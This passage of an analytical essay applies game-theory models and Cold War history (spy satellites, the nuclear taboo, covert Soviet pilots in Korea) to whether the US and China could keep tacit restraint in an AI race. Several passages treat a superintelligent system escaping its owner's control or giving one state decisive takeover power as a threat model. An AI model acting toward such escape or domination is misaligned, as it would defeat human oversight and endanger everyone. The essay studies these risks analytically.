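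Downs and Rocke then simulated tacit gestures in *Tacit Bargaining and Arms Control*. In their model, the cost of new arms rises with the square of the increase, because industry and the political system struggle with sudden jumps. Each side has one best rate of increase, whatever its rival does. Both sides start at that rate, so a failed gesture can't make the race much worse. One side then cuts its build-up, and its rival may be one of three kinds. A reciprocator matches the cut. A rival in Deadlock keeps building at the same rate. A cautious reciprocator makes a smaller cut, so if both sides were adding ten missiles a turn and the first dropped to six, the cautious rival would drop to eight. Downs and Rocke compared seven strategies in a base case and three variations, including one that halved the benefit of arms, and found that the best strategy depends on how likely each kind of rival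 is.

They also built a bias into each side's intelligence about the other. A larger bias than theirs made tacit bargaining "almost impossible", and they thought a smaller one would be historically naive. By their account, the bias in real arms races is at or above the limit of what tacit bargaining can tolerate. In an invented example of how bias undoes restraint, both sides copy each other but overestimate the other's additions by 10 per cent. One cuts its additions from ten missiles to six. The other sees 6.6 and matches it, the first sees about 7.3, and by the sixth round of copying they are back above ten, though neither side has cheated.

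### A long future also makes states bargain harder

Fearon argues that a longer future does harm as well as good, because states must settle which restraint to keep before they can keep it. In his model, two states first choose between two deals, one favouring each state. Each holds out for the deal that favours it, and both lose out from having no agreement until one gives in. They then play a repeated prisoner's dilemma under the chosen deal.

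The more a state cares about the future, the longer it expects to enjoy the better deal and the less it loses by giving in tomorrow instead of today, so both states hold out longer. If there is any delay, the expected wait is inversely proportional to the discount rate. In one of Fearon's examples, where leaders discount the future by 10 per cent a year, the states settle within a year about 63 per cent of the time, and the average wait is one year. At 5 per cent, the average would be two years. When neither state knows how much the other suffers without a deal, Fearon puts the average wait at roughly one divided by the discount rate, or about ten years at 10 per cent.

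Fearon's main case is the early Cold War. Matthew Evangelista, a political scientist, concluded that most American officials in the 1950s were in Deadlock, preferring the risks of an arms race to any agreement they could imagine reaching with Moscow. Fearon thinks that President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, found the race costly but expected the Soviet Union to tire first. In June 1955 Dulles wrote that the Soviet bloc's economy could not match American military output indefinitely, and that this gave the United States bargaining power that it should not "cheaply" give up. An American official today who expected chip controls to keep China behind could make the same argument about AI. China could also hold out if it expected to catch up.

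Fearon also predicts that if states think no deal could be enforced, they will discuss how to make monitoring possible, commit to something vague, or not bargain at all. Washington and Beijing have promised to exchange views, and their presidents have praised "minimum guardrails" without defining them, which fits the prediction. Their behavior fits Deadlock equally well, so it can't show whether either government would accept a limit that it could check.

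Fearon's result warrants some caution. His model allows only two possible deals, and he says that bargaining theory gives no clear answer once states can offer compromises. In some models they settle immediately. His evidence consists of broad comparisons. Disputes over territory, where states expect a settlement to last, often continue for decades, while governments often make short-term agreements on exchange rates. He also accepts that a focal point may bring quicker agreement, which is another advantage of a line such as "none" over a negotiable number.

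The comparison with exchange rates suggests that Washington and Beijing would find it easier to agree on a six-month halt to new training runs than on a permanent ceiling, since less would depend on the terms. But a short halt is also easier to cheat on, because if one side can hide a violation for six months, the other cannot respond before the halt ends.

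## What changes if one side could win for good

Retaliation can deter cheating only while the other country is still able to race. If cheating enabled one country to disable the other's weapons and shut down its AI programme, the loser could not retaliate.

A lead that large is a decisive strategic advantage, meaning that its holder could impose its will on rivals indefinitely. Governments can cooperate when nobody knows when their rivalry will end, because a government that cheats now risks retaliation later. Here, cheating could itself end the rivalry, so the cheater could choose when it ends and avoid retaliation.

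### How small a chance is enough

In this example, the payoffs are still 2.5 a round for mutual restraint, 3.2 for racing alone and 1.0 for a mutual race, and both governments have a discount factor of 0.9. A government that cheats has a probability q of winning for good, after which it gets 10 a round forever. If it fails, its rival races too and both get 1.0 a round from then on.

Holding back for ever is worth 2.5/(1 − 0.9) = 25. Cheating is worth 3.2 now. From the next round, what follows is worth 100 with probability q and 10 otherwise, so in total cheating is worth

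3.2 + 0.9 × [100q + 10(1 − q)] = 12.2 + 81q.

Restraint survives only if cheating is worth no more than 25, the value of restraint, so q, the chance that cheating brings a final victory, must be below about 0.16. When q is zero, cheating is worth less than half as much as restraint. When q is 0.2, cheating is worth 28.4, and a government would cheat even though it expected to fail four times out of five.

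Patience no longer helps much, because a patient government cares more about both the long punishment that follows a failed attempt to cheat and the prospect of a permanent victory. With a discount factor of 0.5, restraint can hold only if q is at most about 0.09. Raising the discount factor to 0.99 increases that limit only to 0.166, and it can never exceed one in six.

The prize of 10 is invented, and the result depends heavily on it. Restraint would hold for any q up to about 0.36 if winning were worth 5 a round, but only up to 0.014 if it were worth 100. So a leader who believes that the winner takes everything would cheat for a chance of about one in seventy. Trump's remark that whoever wins superintelligence wins is, in effect, a claim that the prize is very large.

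The same possibility makes it more dangerous to test a rival's goodwill. In the earlier game, holding back for one round against a rival that was racing anyway reduced a government's payoff by 0.4. If that rival has a 15 per cent chance of winning for good in that round, and the loser gets nothing afterwards, the loss rises to 1.75. A government might therefore decide against a friendly gesture that it would have risked in the earlier game.

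### If winning is also dangerous

This section has so far assumed that the winner would survive and benefit from winning. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) dispute this for superintelligence, which they define as an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They start from the assumptions of people who want the United States to race, without defending them, and argue that racing would be a mistake if those assumptions were true.

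1. Superintelligence would give the first state to build it a decisive military advantage. This requires a sudden leap in capability, because rivals could match or interrupt a gradual one. It also requires a way to defeat nuclear retaliation.
2. Governments understand this and put their own survival first.
3. A government that expected to lose the race would therefore have reason to attack the leader's data centres or chip factories before the leader finished.
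4. A system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces would also be a mortal danger to its owner if it escaped control. The sudden leap in the first premise would leave little time to develop controls, and a race would encourage states to spend less on them.
5. Even a system that stayed under control would give a few people overwhelming power at home, which liberal democracy might not survive.
6. Each state would therefore prefer that nobody built superintelligence, even to building it first.

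If the last step is right, the game is no longer a prisoner's dilemma. Katzke and Futerman call it a trust dilemma, which has the same order of payoffs as the Stag Hunt, so only distrust would make either side race. In their example, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. Their text implies that a side gets 2 if it races alone and 0 if it holds back alone. Their printed table, read in the usual way, swaps the 2 and the 0, which would make holding back better whatever the rival did. With the payoffs in the text, a government should hold back if it thinks the chance that its rival will do the same is more than one in nine.

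This is much more favorable to tacit restraint. Mutual restraint is stable even in a single round, so it needs no threat of punishment, only confidence that the other side is also holding back. But a mutual race is stable too. Katzke and Futerman doubt that promises could provide that confidence, because no realistic commitment would outweigh a state's fear for its survival. They rely on verification instead.

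The argument depends most on the fourth premise, and in particular on how large each government thinks the danger is. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) derives the payoffs used above and shows how much they depend on the risk of catastrophe. Gan, an economist, values a country's survival at 1 and strategic control at a further 4. A country that races alone gains all the control, runs a 20 per cent risk of catastrophe and pays 0.8 for development. Its payoff is 0.8 × 5 − 0.8 = 3.2, which beats the 2.5 from mutual restraint. If the risk were above 34 per cent, racing alone would be worth less than 2.5 and the game would become a trust dilemma. Gan says that no evidence guides his values for survival and control, and he chose the risks for illustration too.

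Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, treat the cost of catastrophe, C, as the unknown. Two states each choose to race or to pause. A safe win is worth 1, and a safe loss is worth from 0 to 1. There is a 15 per cent chance of a catastrophe that costs both sides C, but only if the winner raced.

If two states are equally capable, the loser gets nothing, and there is little uncertainty about the technology, the formulas give three outcomes.

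- If C is below about 1.6, both states race.
- If C is between 1.6 and 8.9, the states are in a trust dilemma.
- If C is above 8.9, each state pauses whatever the other does.

Someone who thinks losing control of superintelligence could mean human extinction would probably put C well above 1.6. But the two states may not be equally matched. If the leader would win nine times out of ten when both made the same choice, it would pause whatever the follower did once C reached about 1, while the follower would keep racing until C reached about 3.7. Between those values, the leader pauses and the follower tries to overtake it. Advice to Washington that assumes equal rivals could therefore be badly wrong.

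The model also makes a pause unusually attractive, because a state that pauses can still win, and always wins safely. Mutual restraint therefore means a slower and perfectly safe race. A ban that left nobody with superintelligence would have different payoffs. Roussel and colleagues also argue that the perceived harm from losing control is rising, but none of their evidence shows what Xi or Trump believes. It consists mainly of expert letters, American opinion polls and government measures such as President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, which Trump has since revoked.

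The fifth premise is about the United States, because China has no liberal democracy to lose. Communist Party leaders might well fear a general or a laboratory chief who controlled such a system, though.

Even a government that accepts the danger may race if it distrusts its rival. In Katzke and Futerman's example, Washington thinks it has a 90 per cent chance of controlling the superintelligence it is about to build. It also thinks that if it stops, there is a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore races, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. If it thought the chance of China building one was 5 per cent, it would stop. The example leaves out whatever Washington would gain by winning, and that gain would make stopping harder.

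### Doubts that any AI lead would be decisive

Both the case for racing and Katzke and Futerman's reply assume that the first state to build superintelligence could dominate the others. James Fearon, whose bargaining model was discussed earlier, doubts this in an essay for *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues. He argues that even very advanced AI probably could not find and destroy all of a well-prepared opponent's nuclear weapons, or reliably shoot down the ones that survived. Nobody could realistically test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys, move its weapons unpredictably and keep its command systems off outside networks. Even a country with a huge AI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional weapons could not safely invade a nuclear-armed rival.

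If Fearon is right, the q in the worked example is close to zero. The loser of a round can still retaliate, so the ordinary logic of repeated dealings applies again. His argument casts doubt on the simplest route to final victory, but it doesn't rule out every route to domination. A lead that let one state subvert another's institutions or ruin its economy might do lasting harm even if the other kept its missiles. Fearon himself worries about mass subversion and about AI helping small groups obtain weapons of mass destruction.

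However, governments act on what they believe. Karl Mueller, in the same volume, notes that a state might attack a rival's AI programme because it fears a disarming strike, even if such a strike is technically infeasible. Similarly, a government that wrongly estimates q at 0.3 will break a restraint that it would have done better to keep. Convincing both governments that an AI lead would not be decisive might support restraint as much as any monitoring would.

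Sarah Kreps objects to slowing down for a different reason. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period in which neither side knows how close the other is to a breakthrough, and that a faster, more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage replies in effect that speed is already making companies cut corners on safety. Kreps's argument counts more against a long halt without inspections, which would prolong the uncertainty, than against a halt that both sides can observe.

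If no lead is decisive, a shared danger may still slow both sides. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, study two firms that choose at every moment how fast to develop AI. Safety research advances at a fixed speed. Whenever the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits for good. Neither firm can win outright, and one that pauses can restart at any time.

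Suppose racing at full speed raises both firms' profits by 10 per cent a year, and safety research moves half as fast as development, so keeping pace with it raises profits by 5 per cent a year. The formulas imply that, for two firms level with each other and with safety research, joint pacing is better than joint racing only if racing carries a disaster risk equivalent to at least about 5 per cent a year. When the risk is low, only racing is an equilibrium of the two. When it is intermediate, both are, so the firms could get stuck in either. When it is high, racing stops being an equilibrium. Faster safety research makes pacing easier, but it doesn't remove the racing equilibrium, even when it moves almost as fast as development.

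Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that can keep new capabilities hidden for a fixed time before releasing them. The longer the delay, the larger the lead a firm can build before its rival responds, and the harder it is to sustain pacing. Their players are profit-seeking firms, and they say only, in a footnote, that the results might apply to the United States and China. A government might care much more than a firm about disaster, which would favour pacing, but it might also care about dominance in a way their profit formula leaves out.

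### How long a pause leaves to respond

Gan models a halt in which one side might secretly advance. The leader and the follower both stop capability research but continue safety research. The follower starts six months behind, but if it broke out of the halt, it would need 12 months to reach the leader's frozen level. About 81 per cent of its initial progress comes from diffusion, the spread of knowledge from the leader's work, so it slows down as it closes the gap and has less left to copy.

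The leader has those 12 months to respond, less any time it needs to restart its own programme. It might still be able to answer a breakout it discovers in month 11, but not one it discovers in month 13.

Each country agrees to a level of monitoring and pays for it before choosing whether to cheat. Inspectors may find a breakout at any time, at random. If they find it within the response window, the other side restarts and both get the 1.0 of a mutual race. If they don't, the cheater gets 3.2. Cheating therefore stops paying once the chance of timely discovery, p, satisfies

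3.2(1 − p) + 1.0p ≤ 2.5,

which gives p of at least 0.7/2.2, or about 32 per cent.

That requirement is surprisingly low, since inspectors would make a finding only about once every 31 months on average. This much monitoring would remove the incentive to cheat, but a government that cheated anyway would still succeed 68 per cent of the time, so a rival that had misjudged its motives would have little protection. A leader who wanted to hold the chance of a successful breakout to 10 per cent would need about six times as much monitoring.

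The difficulty grows during the pause because both countries keep adding chips. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months and that four times the compute only doubles the speed of research, so research capacity doubles every year. A breakout begun later in the pause starts from the same level of capability but goes faster, so the leader has less time to respond even though the visible gap between the two countries hasn't changed. The table gives Gan's figures, with the cost of monitoring in the same units as the payoffs.

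| Months into the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Cost to each side of enough monitoring | What each side has left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.86 | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 1.20 | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.10 | 1.46 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 1.80 | 0.70 |

Before subtracting the burden of monitoring, each side's payoff from mutual restraint is 1.5 higher than from a race, so neither will accept a monitoring burden above 1.5. The burden needed to deter a breakout passes that limit at month 18.9, when the catch-up time falls below 6.89 months. After that, the two governments could still deter a breakout, but they would rather race than do the monitoring it requires.

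Month 18.9 is not a forecast, because the date depends heavily on the assumptions. Halving the cost of monitoring extends the agreement to month 31.8, and doubling it prevents the agreement from starting. The agreement ends in month 10.9 if the leader needs two months to restart, or if compute doubles every three months. An agreement that also obliged both sides to do equal safety research could last until month 25.5, because restraint would be safer and therefore worth more. Monitoring that suits the first year of a pause will not suit the third, so the two governments could tighten it on a schedule or plan an earlier end to the pause.

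The window is also shorter between closer rivals. A follower six months behind but with as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months. At Gan's standard cost, the two could not begin an agreement. Bessent estimates that the United States leads by three to six months in AI and by much more in chips, which is closer to the main example. If China closed the gap in chips, a mutual pause would probably become harder to keep, even if its models remained just as far behind.

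Gan has to assume that overtaking the leader's frozen level is decisive, but his own simulation gives a reason to doubt this. In it, the follower breaks out and the leader does nothing until a planned 36-month pause ends. The follower gets ahead, but it then has no one to copy, and its own research is slow. The leader restarts and still reaches the most advanced level first, at month 39.6. So the breakout would be decisive only if the follower could use its lead while it lasted, for example to cripple the leader's data centres. Fearon's doubts apply here too.

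A greater danger from racing could also weaken the agreement. The threat to restart the race deters cheating only if it is believable. In the takeoff scenario from which Gan draws many of his assumptions, a race carries an 80 per cent risk of catastrophe, compared with 40 per cent in the payoffs used so far. At that level of risk, a leader that discovered a breakout would rather keep waiting than join the race, so the follower could cheat without fear of a response. The threat would become believable only after about six months of safety research had made a race survivable enough. The agreement could then hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. A shared fear of catastrophe therefore helps if it makes each side afraid to race alone, but it can do harm if it only makes each side afraid to respond to the other's cheating.

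### Restraint without agreed monitoring

Gan's agreement is explicit rather than tacit, since both sides accept the monitoring, pay for it and share its results. The findings are always true. If neither side could detect a breakout, both would race.

In practice each side would have its own intelligence services, which might be enough at first. A government that already had a 32 per cent chance of discovering a breakout within a year could keep the bargain without inspectors and save their cost. But if its services never improved, two years into the pause the window would have shrunk to 5.74 months and the chance of discovery within it to about 17 per cent. Cheating would then be worth 2.8 on average. Services that started with a 50 per cent chance of discovery would deter a breakout only until about month 20.

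Secret intelligence also makes the response less certain. An inspector's report that both governments had agreed to accept would give the injured side a public reason to restart. A satellite image or an intercepted message might persuade only the people who had seen it, and the accused government could deny everything. The intelligence might also be wrong. Gan's model leaves out false findings, which he thinks could make agreement harder. It also leaves out repeated renewals, which could make agreement easier.

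Vaynman and Volpe, in the volume on the AGI race, doubt that governments could agree to inspect AI. The same systems serve civilian and military purposes, so an inspector who could confirm compliance would also see economic and military secrets. Katzke and Futerman accept this for AI in general, but expect a project to build superintelligence to stand out from ordinary AI work and be easier to check. That expectation may have been reasonable in 2024, but is less convincing if companies reach superintelligence by gradually improving the models they already sell.

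### Races in the laboratory

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) offers some evidence on whether people behave as these models assume. Online participants played in pairs, each as a company developing a technology, and the analysis covered 338 people in 172 pairs. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe, which moved them one step forward, and Unsafe, which moved them one and a half.

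Playing Unsafe also earned more in each round. Against a Safe rival, a player earned 2.4 for playing Unsafe and 1.0 for playing Safe; against an Unsafe rival, the player earned 2.0 and 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round. The player further ahead then won 100, or the two split the prize if they were level. But the winner might suffer a setback and lose everything. The chance of this rose with the share of rounds in which the winner had played Unsafe, up to 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

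Before the experiment, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that the group with a 90 per cent maximum would play Unsafe less often than the group with a 60 per cent maximum. They found no significant difference. A separate test of each person's appetite for risk also did not predict who played Unsafe.

The most reliable of the other patterns was that people tended to play Unsafe after their rival had done so. When two players were level and one had just played Safe, that player's odds of switching to Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high if the rival had just played Unsafe. This is roughly what tit-for-tat would produce, and it suggests that one side's recklessness can spread to the other.

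The effect of falling behind, which gives the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just played Safe, each step of lead reduced a player's odds of playing Unsafe by about a quarter, but this result was statistically significant only when the analysis controlled for each player's first move. For a player who had just played Unsafe against a Safe rival, the estimated effect was small and in the opposite direction. Fernández Domingos and Han found all of this after their original predictions had failed, so it needs to be confirmed in a new experiment.

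Pham, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, had seven language models play the same game and compared them with the human players. Over the first five rounds, people played Unsafe 56 per cent of the time, while the models' rates ranged from 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano to 83 per cent for Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite. GPT-5.4-nano was close to the human average, at 54 per cent, but its choices did not depend on its rival's last move the way people's did.

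Some models may not follow the game at all. In a separate check, Pham and colleagues questioned a small model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. It recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time, but it worked out how a round would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. They also replaced Safe and Unsafe with P and Q and set the same game in different stories. Changing the story shifted the model's behaviour by up to 34 percentage points when P meant Safe, but made no difference when Q meant Safe. A government that used language models to simulate Chinese or American decisions could easily mistake these effects for strategy.

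The human experiment is a limited guide to how states behave. No advisers, generals or companies pressed the players to go faster. In every round, players also saw their rival's last choice, progress and accumulated risk, which is much more than Washington and Beijing know about each other. The experiment so cannot show how people behave when they have to guess whether a rival is cheating.

The game also could not test whether fear of a common catastrophe makes rivals hold back, because a setback wiped out only the winner's earnings. An experiment in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would better resemble the dispute over superintelligence.

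## Unwritten rules between the United States and the Soviet Union

The Cold War is better evidence than any laboratory game of how nuclear-armed governments behave over decades. In *The Long Peace* (1986), the historian John Lewis Gaddis asked why the United States and the Soviet Union had not gone to war with each other since 1945, although they disagreed about almost everything. Part of his answer was that there were only two great powers, their economies hardly depended on each other, and both feared nuclear war. He also argued that the two governments had learned to follow certain rules that they never wrote down and seldom admitted to.

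He inferred five of these rules from their behaviour, and each fits at least one well-known episode.

1. Respect the other side's sphere of influence. President Eisenhower refused to intervene when revolts broke out in East Germany in 1953 and in Hungary and Poland in 1956, as The Republic of Agora (2023) recounts.
2. Avoid direct military clashes. When Stalin blockaded West Berlin in 1948, the Western allies flew in supplies instead of sending an armed convoy, and Soviet forces did not shoot the aircraft down. Stalin lifted the blockade after eleven months.
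3. Use nuclear weapons only as a last resort. Eisenhower's administration seriously considered using them to end the Korean War, according to *Nuclear Shibboleths* (2025), but the armistice of July 1953 came without them.
4. Prefer a predictable oddity to an unpredictable reform. Nobody would have designed West Berlin, a Western enclave deep inside East Germany. When the East German government walled it off in 1961, President Kennedy left the wall standing, because any attempt to tidy up the city's status might have started a war.
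5. Do not undermine the other side's leaders. While the Watergate scandal was destroying Richard Nixon's presidency, Moscow made little of it, and Leonid Brezhnev received him there only weeks before he resigned in August 1974.

### Learning to live with spy satellites

In the late 1950s the United States photographed the Soviet Union from U-2 aircraft, until Soviet air defences shot one down in May 1960. That August an American satellite returned its first usable film. No treaty settled whether one state could photograph another from orbit.

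The Soviet Union tried to have reconnaissance satellites banned. A Soviet draft declaration of principles for outer space specifically raised such a ban, according to a declassified American paper in CSIS's *NSC Action 2454* (2019). *Little Accord On Space Co-operation*, a September 1962 newspaper report in Papers Past, lists a Soviet demand to prohibit space vehicles that carried "espionage" equipment.

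Washington defended the principle of reconnaissance while saying as little as possible about its own satellites. The State Department's *Record of Action at the 502d Meeting of the National Security Council*, from July 1962, includes recommendations to publicly defend the legitimacy of observing from space whenever Moscow pressed for a ban, and to call some weather satellites "photographic" so that the public would get used to the idea. American diplomats also drafted their UN proposals on returning stray spacecraft and paying for damage so that neither would affect the reconnaissance programme.

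The Soviet demand then faded, although nobody formally withdrew it. In July 1963 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, told the Belgian foreign minister that satellites could now do the work of inspectors, and joked about showing him Soviet photographs. That December the UN General Assembly adopted legal principles for space, Resolution 1962, which did not ban photography from orbit. According to a memo declassified by the NRO (2015), the agency that runs American spy satellites, the Soviet bloc still kept its original position, now arguing from general phrases in the resolution, such as the requirement that states use space "for the benefit and in the interests of all mankind". Soviet diplomats thus kept the legal argument available after their government had stopped pressing it, and nobody can date the new rule to a particular day. The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 does not forbid photography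 from orbit either.

One reason for the change is that the Soviet Union flew its first successful photographic satellite in April 1962, and from then on a ban would have deprived it of satellite photographs too.

The other reason is that a state can gain from being seen. If a government has 25 missiles and its rival can't count them, the rival may fear that there are 200 and build several hundred of its own, which leaves the first government worse off than if it had let the rival look. Being seen doesn't help a government that is bluffing, as Khrushchev was in the late 1950s, when he boasted of a missile force he did not have. In September 1961 American intelligence, relying largely on satellite film, cut its estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers to between 10 and 25, and American officials soon let Moscow know that the bluff had failed. After that Khrushchev had much less to hide.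 As Soviet forces grew later in the decade, photographs of them helped to deter an American attack.

Washington gained more, and sooner, because the Soviet Union was a closed society and the United States was not. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Surveillance from Space* (1963) sets out the American case that, in an age of nuclear rockets, a country had to know about warlike preparations behind closed borders. According to The Space Review, American analysts could state flatly by 1968 that the Soviet Union had set up no new complexes for intercontinental missiles in the past year. A government with that kind of knowledge does not have to arm for the worst case it can imagine.

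The Soviet Union tolerated American satellites at first partly because it could not stop them. In 1962 it had no proven way to destroy a satellite and could do little but complain. By the end of the decade it was testing weapons that could destroy one, yet it still left American satellites alone, which is better evidence of restraint. The two governments put the rule into writing in the 1972 treaty limiting missile defences. They promised not to interfere with each other's "national technical means" of verification, a phrase that covers a state's own satellites, sensors and other intelligence. They also promised not to defeat those means by deliberately hiding things. The same provisions later mattered a great deal for SALT II.

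### Nuclear weapons as a last resort

The usual explanation for the absence of nuclear war is deterrence, since each superpower knew that the other would strike back. This explains well enough why they never used nuclear weapons on each other, but not why the United States refrained from using them in long wars against countries without them. Tannenwald (1999), in *The Nuclear Taboo*, considers the deterrence account "either wrong or incomplete". She argues that a taboo also held American leaders back, and she allows that luck played a part.

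In a later book with the same title, Tannenwald examines four occasions on which American leaders considered using nuclear weapons: Japan in 1945, Korea, Vietnam and the Gulf War of 1991. They used the weapons only against Japan, before any taboo existed. Neither Iraq nor North Vietnam could have retaliated with nuclear weapons, though North Vietnam's allies could have.

Some of the best evidence for the nuclear taboo comes from people who disliked it. According to the minutes of a National Security Council meeting in March 1953, Eisenhower and Dulles agreed that the "tabu" on atomic weapons would somehow have to be destroyed. They would have had little reason to destroy a taboo that did not affect them. But a leader can be affected by a taboo because breaking it would be politically damaging, without thinking the taboo is right.

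Tannenwald herself sets out the reply from scholars who explain state behaviour by self-interest. They argue that nuclear weapons are uniquely destructive and nobody can defend against them, so a convention against using them makes sense for every state, especially the strongest. Not using them at all was also an obvious focal point. The United States had powerful conventional forces and gained from keeping its wars non-nuclear. It also had practical reasons not to use atomic bombs in Korea, because its allies were alarmed at the idea, its stockpile was limited, and the war offered few suitable targets.

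No single case settles whether a tacit bargain or a norm explains nuclear restraint, because leaders seldom face a choice in which using the bomb would clearly work and clearly do them no harm. But each explanation fits different cases. Between the superpowers, each side's restraint depended on the other's, which makes it look like a tacit bargain backed by fear. American restraint towards Iraq in 1991 didn't depend on anything Iraq did with nuclear weapons, so a norm explains it better, whether American leaders believed in the norm or only feared the outcry if they broke it.

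That norm took decades to develop, and much of the pressure for it came from outside the two governments. In *Stigmatizing the Bomb* (2005), Tannenwald attributes it to a worldwide grassroots movement against nuclear weapons, Cold War power politics, and the efforts of states without them.

### The air war that both sides hid

The Korean War was an exception to the rule against direct clashes. From November 1950 until the armistice, Soviet fighter pilots fought American pilots over North Korea. They flew from bases in Manchuria, in regiments of 35 to 40 MiG-15s, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Russians in MiG Alley*. Their aircraft carried Chinese or North Korean markings, and commanders kept the pilots away from the sea and the front line so that none could be captured.

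The Soviet pilots' disguise in the Korean War didn't fool Washington for long. American linguists listened to the Soviet air force's frequencies from a university in Seoul, as one of them recalls in American Heritage. They heard Soviet ground controllers directing Soviet pilots against American ones, according to RallyPoint's *Korean War*. The American government chose not to publish this, and the secret largely held until Washington declassified a wave of intelligence documents half a century later, according to Lawfare's review of the political scientist Austin Carson's *Secret Wars*.

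Carson attributes the secrecy to both governments' fear of escalation. Intervening covertly keeps hawks at home from demanding more and signals to the rival that the intervention will stay limited. The rival has a reason to help keep the secret, because exposing it would lead its own hawks to demand a response. Carson's *Facing Off and Saving Face* (2015) develops the argument for Korea, treating secrecy as a way to create limits in war that both sides can sustain. Reviewers in ISSF's *Roundtable 11-18 on Secret Wars* describe the result as collusion between entrenched enemies.

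Another possible explanation is that publishing the facts would have revealed to Moscow that Americans were listening to its radio traffic, which intelligence services are very reluctant to disclose. But Paul Nitze, who ran the State Department's policy planning staff during most of the war, later gave the same reason as Carson. He said that if the government had published the facts, the public would have expected it to do something about them.

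The working rule in Korea was therefore narrower than the one Gaddis wrote down. American and Soviet forces could shoot at each other as long as neither government had to admit it. This restraint depended on voters not knowing whom their pilots were fighting, which is uncomfortable for a democracy, and on few people outside the two governments being able to find out.

### How much the rules explain

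Gaddis drew up his list of rules by looking back over forty years and asking what the two sides had avoided doing, so the list is bound to fit the past, much as Legro warned about norms. A rule is more convincing when someone wanted to break it and left a record of why he didn't. Nitze's recollection and the minutes of March 1953 are evidence of this kind, but both are American. Soviet archives were still closed in 1986, so Gaddis had to infer Moscow's reasons mostly from its conduct.

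The rule about spheres of influence is the easiest to doubt. No conference established it, and Roosevelt, Churchill and Stalin did not agree to divide Europe at Yalta in February 1945, although many people believe they did, according to the encyclopedia article *Superpower Diplomacy*. The American diplomat Charles Bohlen called the split between the Soviet bloc and the rest of the world a "disagreeable fact", and Allison's *The New Spheres of Influence* treats Washington's acceptance of it as a basis of American strategy for decades. But Soviet troops already occupied eastern Europe, and the United States could have removed them only by risking a world war. Eisenhower may therefore have stayed out of Hungary only because he was deterred, rather than because he was following a rule.

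Stalin seems to have thought in terms of reciprocity, at least in Asia. In August 1945 he signed a treaty with China's nationalist leader, Chiang Kai-shek, instead of backing the communist Mao Zedong. The historian Sergey Radchenko argues that he did so because the treaty rested on the Yalta agreements, which made Soviet gains look legitimate in a way that a deal with Mao could not have. This part of Stalin's sphere was therefore based on written agreements and wasn't purely tacit.

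Gaddis later took a much darker view of Stalin. In his post-Cold War essay *The Tragedy of Cold War History*, he found it hard to see any long-term basis for coexistence with Stalin, because Stalin's idea of his own security meant insecurity for everyone else. He also noted that Stalin was cautious and would back down when resisted. If both judgements are right, the early rules can't have rested on goodwill. Stalin wanted to dominate his neighbours, but he still ended the Berlin blockade and disguised his pilots because he did not want a war with the United States.

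The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 is the hardest case to reconcile with the rules. Khrushchev broke the rule about spheres of influence by secretly putting nuclear missiles in Cuba, 90 miles from Florida. The two sides also clashed directly on 27 October, when Soviet crews shot down an American U-2 over the island and killed its pilot. Kennedy did not retaliate. The next day Khrushchev agreed to remove the missiles in return for a public American pledge not to invade Cuba and a private promise to withdraw American missiles from Turkey. Both governments concealed the promise about Turkey, much as they had kept quiet about the pilots in Korea.

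Neither side tried anything similar after the Cuban missile crisis, so Gaddis's defenders can argue that both learned from it to keep the rule. But a rule they learned from the crisis can't explain how they survived it.

Bipolarity and nuclear weapons might be enough to explain the peace, without any unwritten rules. With only two great powers, each could concentrate on watching the other, and no ally was important enough to drag either into a war. Nuclear weapons made any such war look suicidal. Even nuclear weapons may not have been necessary. In "The Essential Irrelevance of Nuclear Weapons", a chapter of *Quiet Cataclysm*, Mueller (1995) argues that the memory of the Second World War, and the prospect of another like it, would have kept the superpowers from fighting each other anyway.

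These explanations are probably enough to account for the absence of open war between the superpowers, but they explain specific behavior less well. Fear of nuclear war does not by itself explain why a government would stop protesting about satellites, or say nothing about the nationality of the pilots shooting at its aircraft. The case for unwritten rules is strongest for habits like these, which are much smaller achievements than forty years of peace.

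The peace was also limited to the two superpowers. E-International Relations quotes Gaddis's admission that the period saw "protracted and devastating limited wars", and reports that Brecher and Wilkenfeld criticized him for looking only at direct war between the superpowers. Hungarians suffered under the first of his rules, respect for spheres of influence. Hoffmann (1987) judged the superpowers' rules ethically flawed and ultimately unstable. If the United States and China settled rules for AI between themselves, other countries could likewise have to live with the results.

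### Rules learned through crises

Between 1948 and 1962, the United States and the Soviet Union went through the Berlin blockade, the Korean War, the revolts in eastern Europe, a second Berlin crisis and the Cuban missile crisis. They set up a direct line between their capitals only after these crises. During the second Berlin crisis, advisers gave Kennedy a four-phase escalation plan whose last phase involved general nuclear war. The two governments learned their unwritten rules from repeated frightening crises, each of which both survived.

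AI may not allow as many attempts at working out such rules. The first serious crisis might also be the last if a breakout could be decisive or a system escaped control for good. Hiroshima also showed everyone what the nuclear rules were meant to prevent before a second country had nuclear weapons, but AI has had no comparable demonstration.

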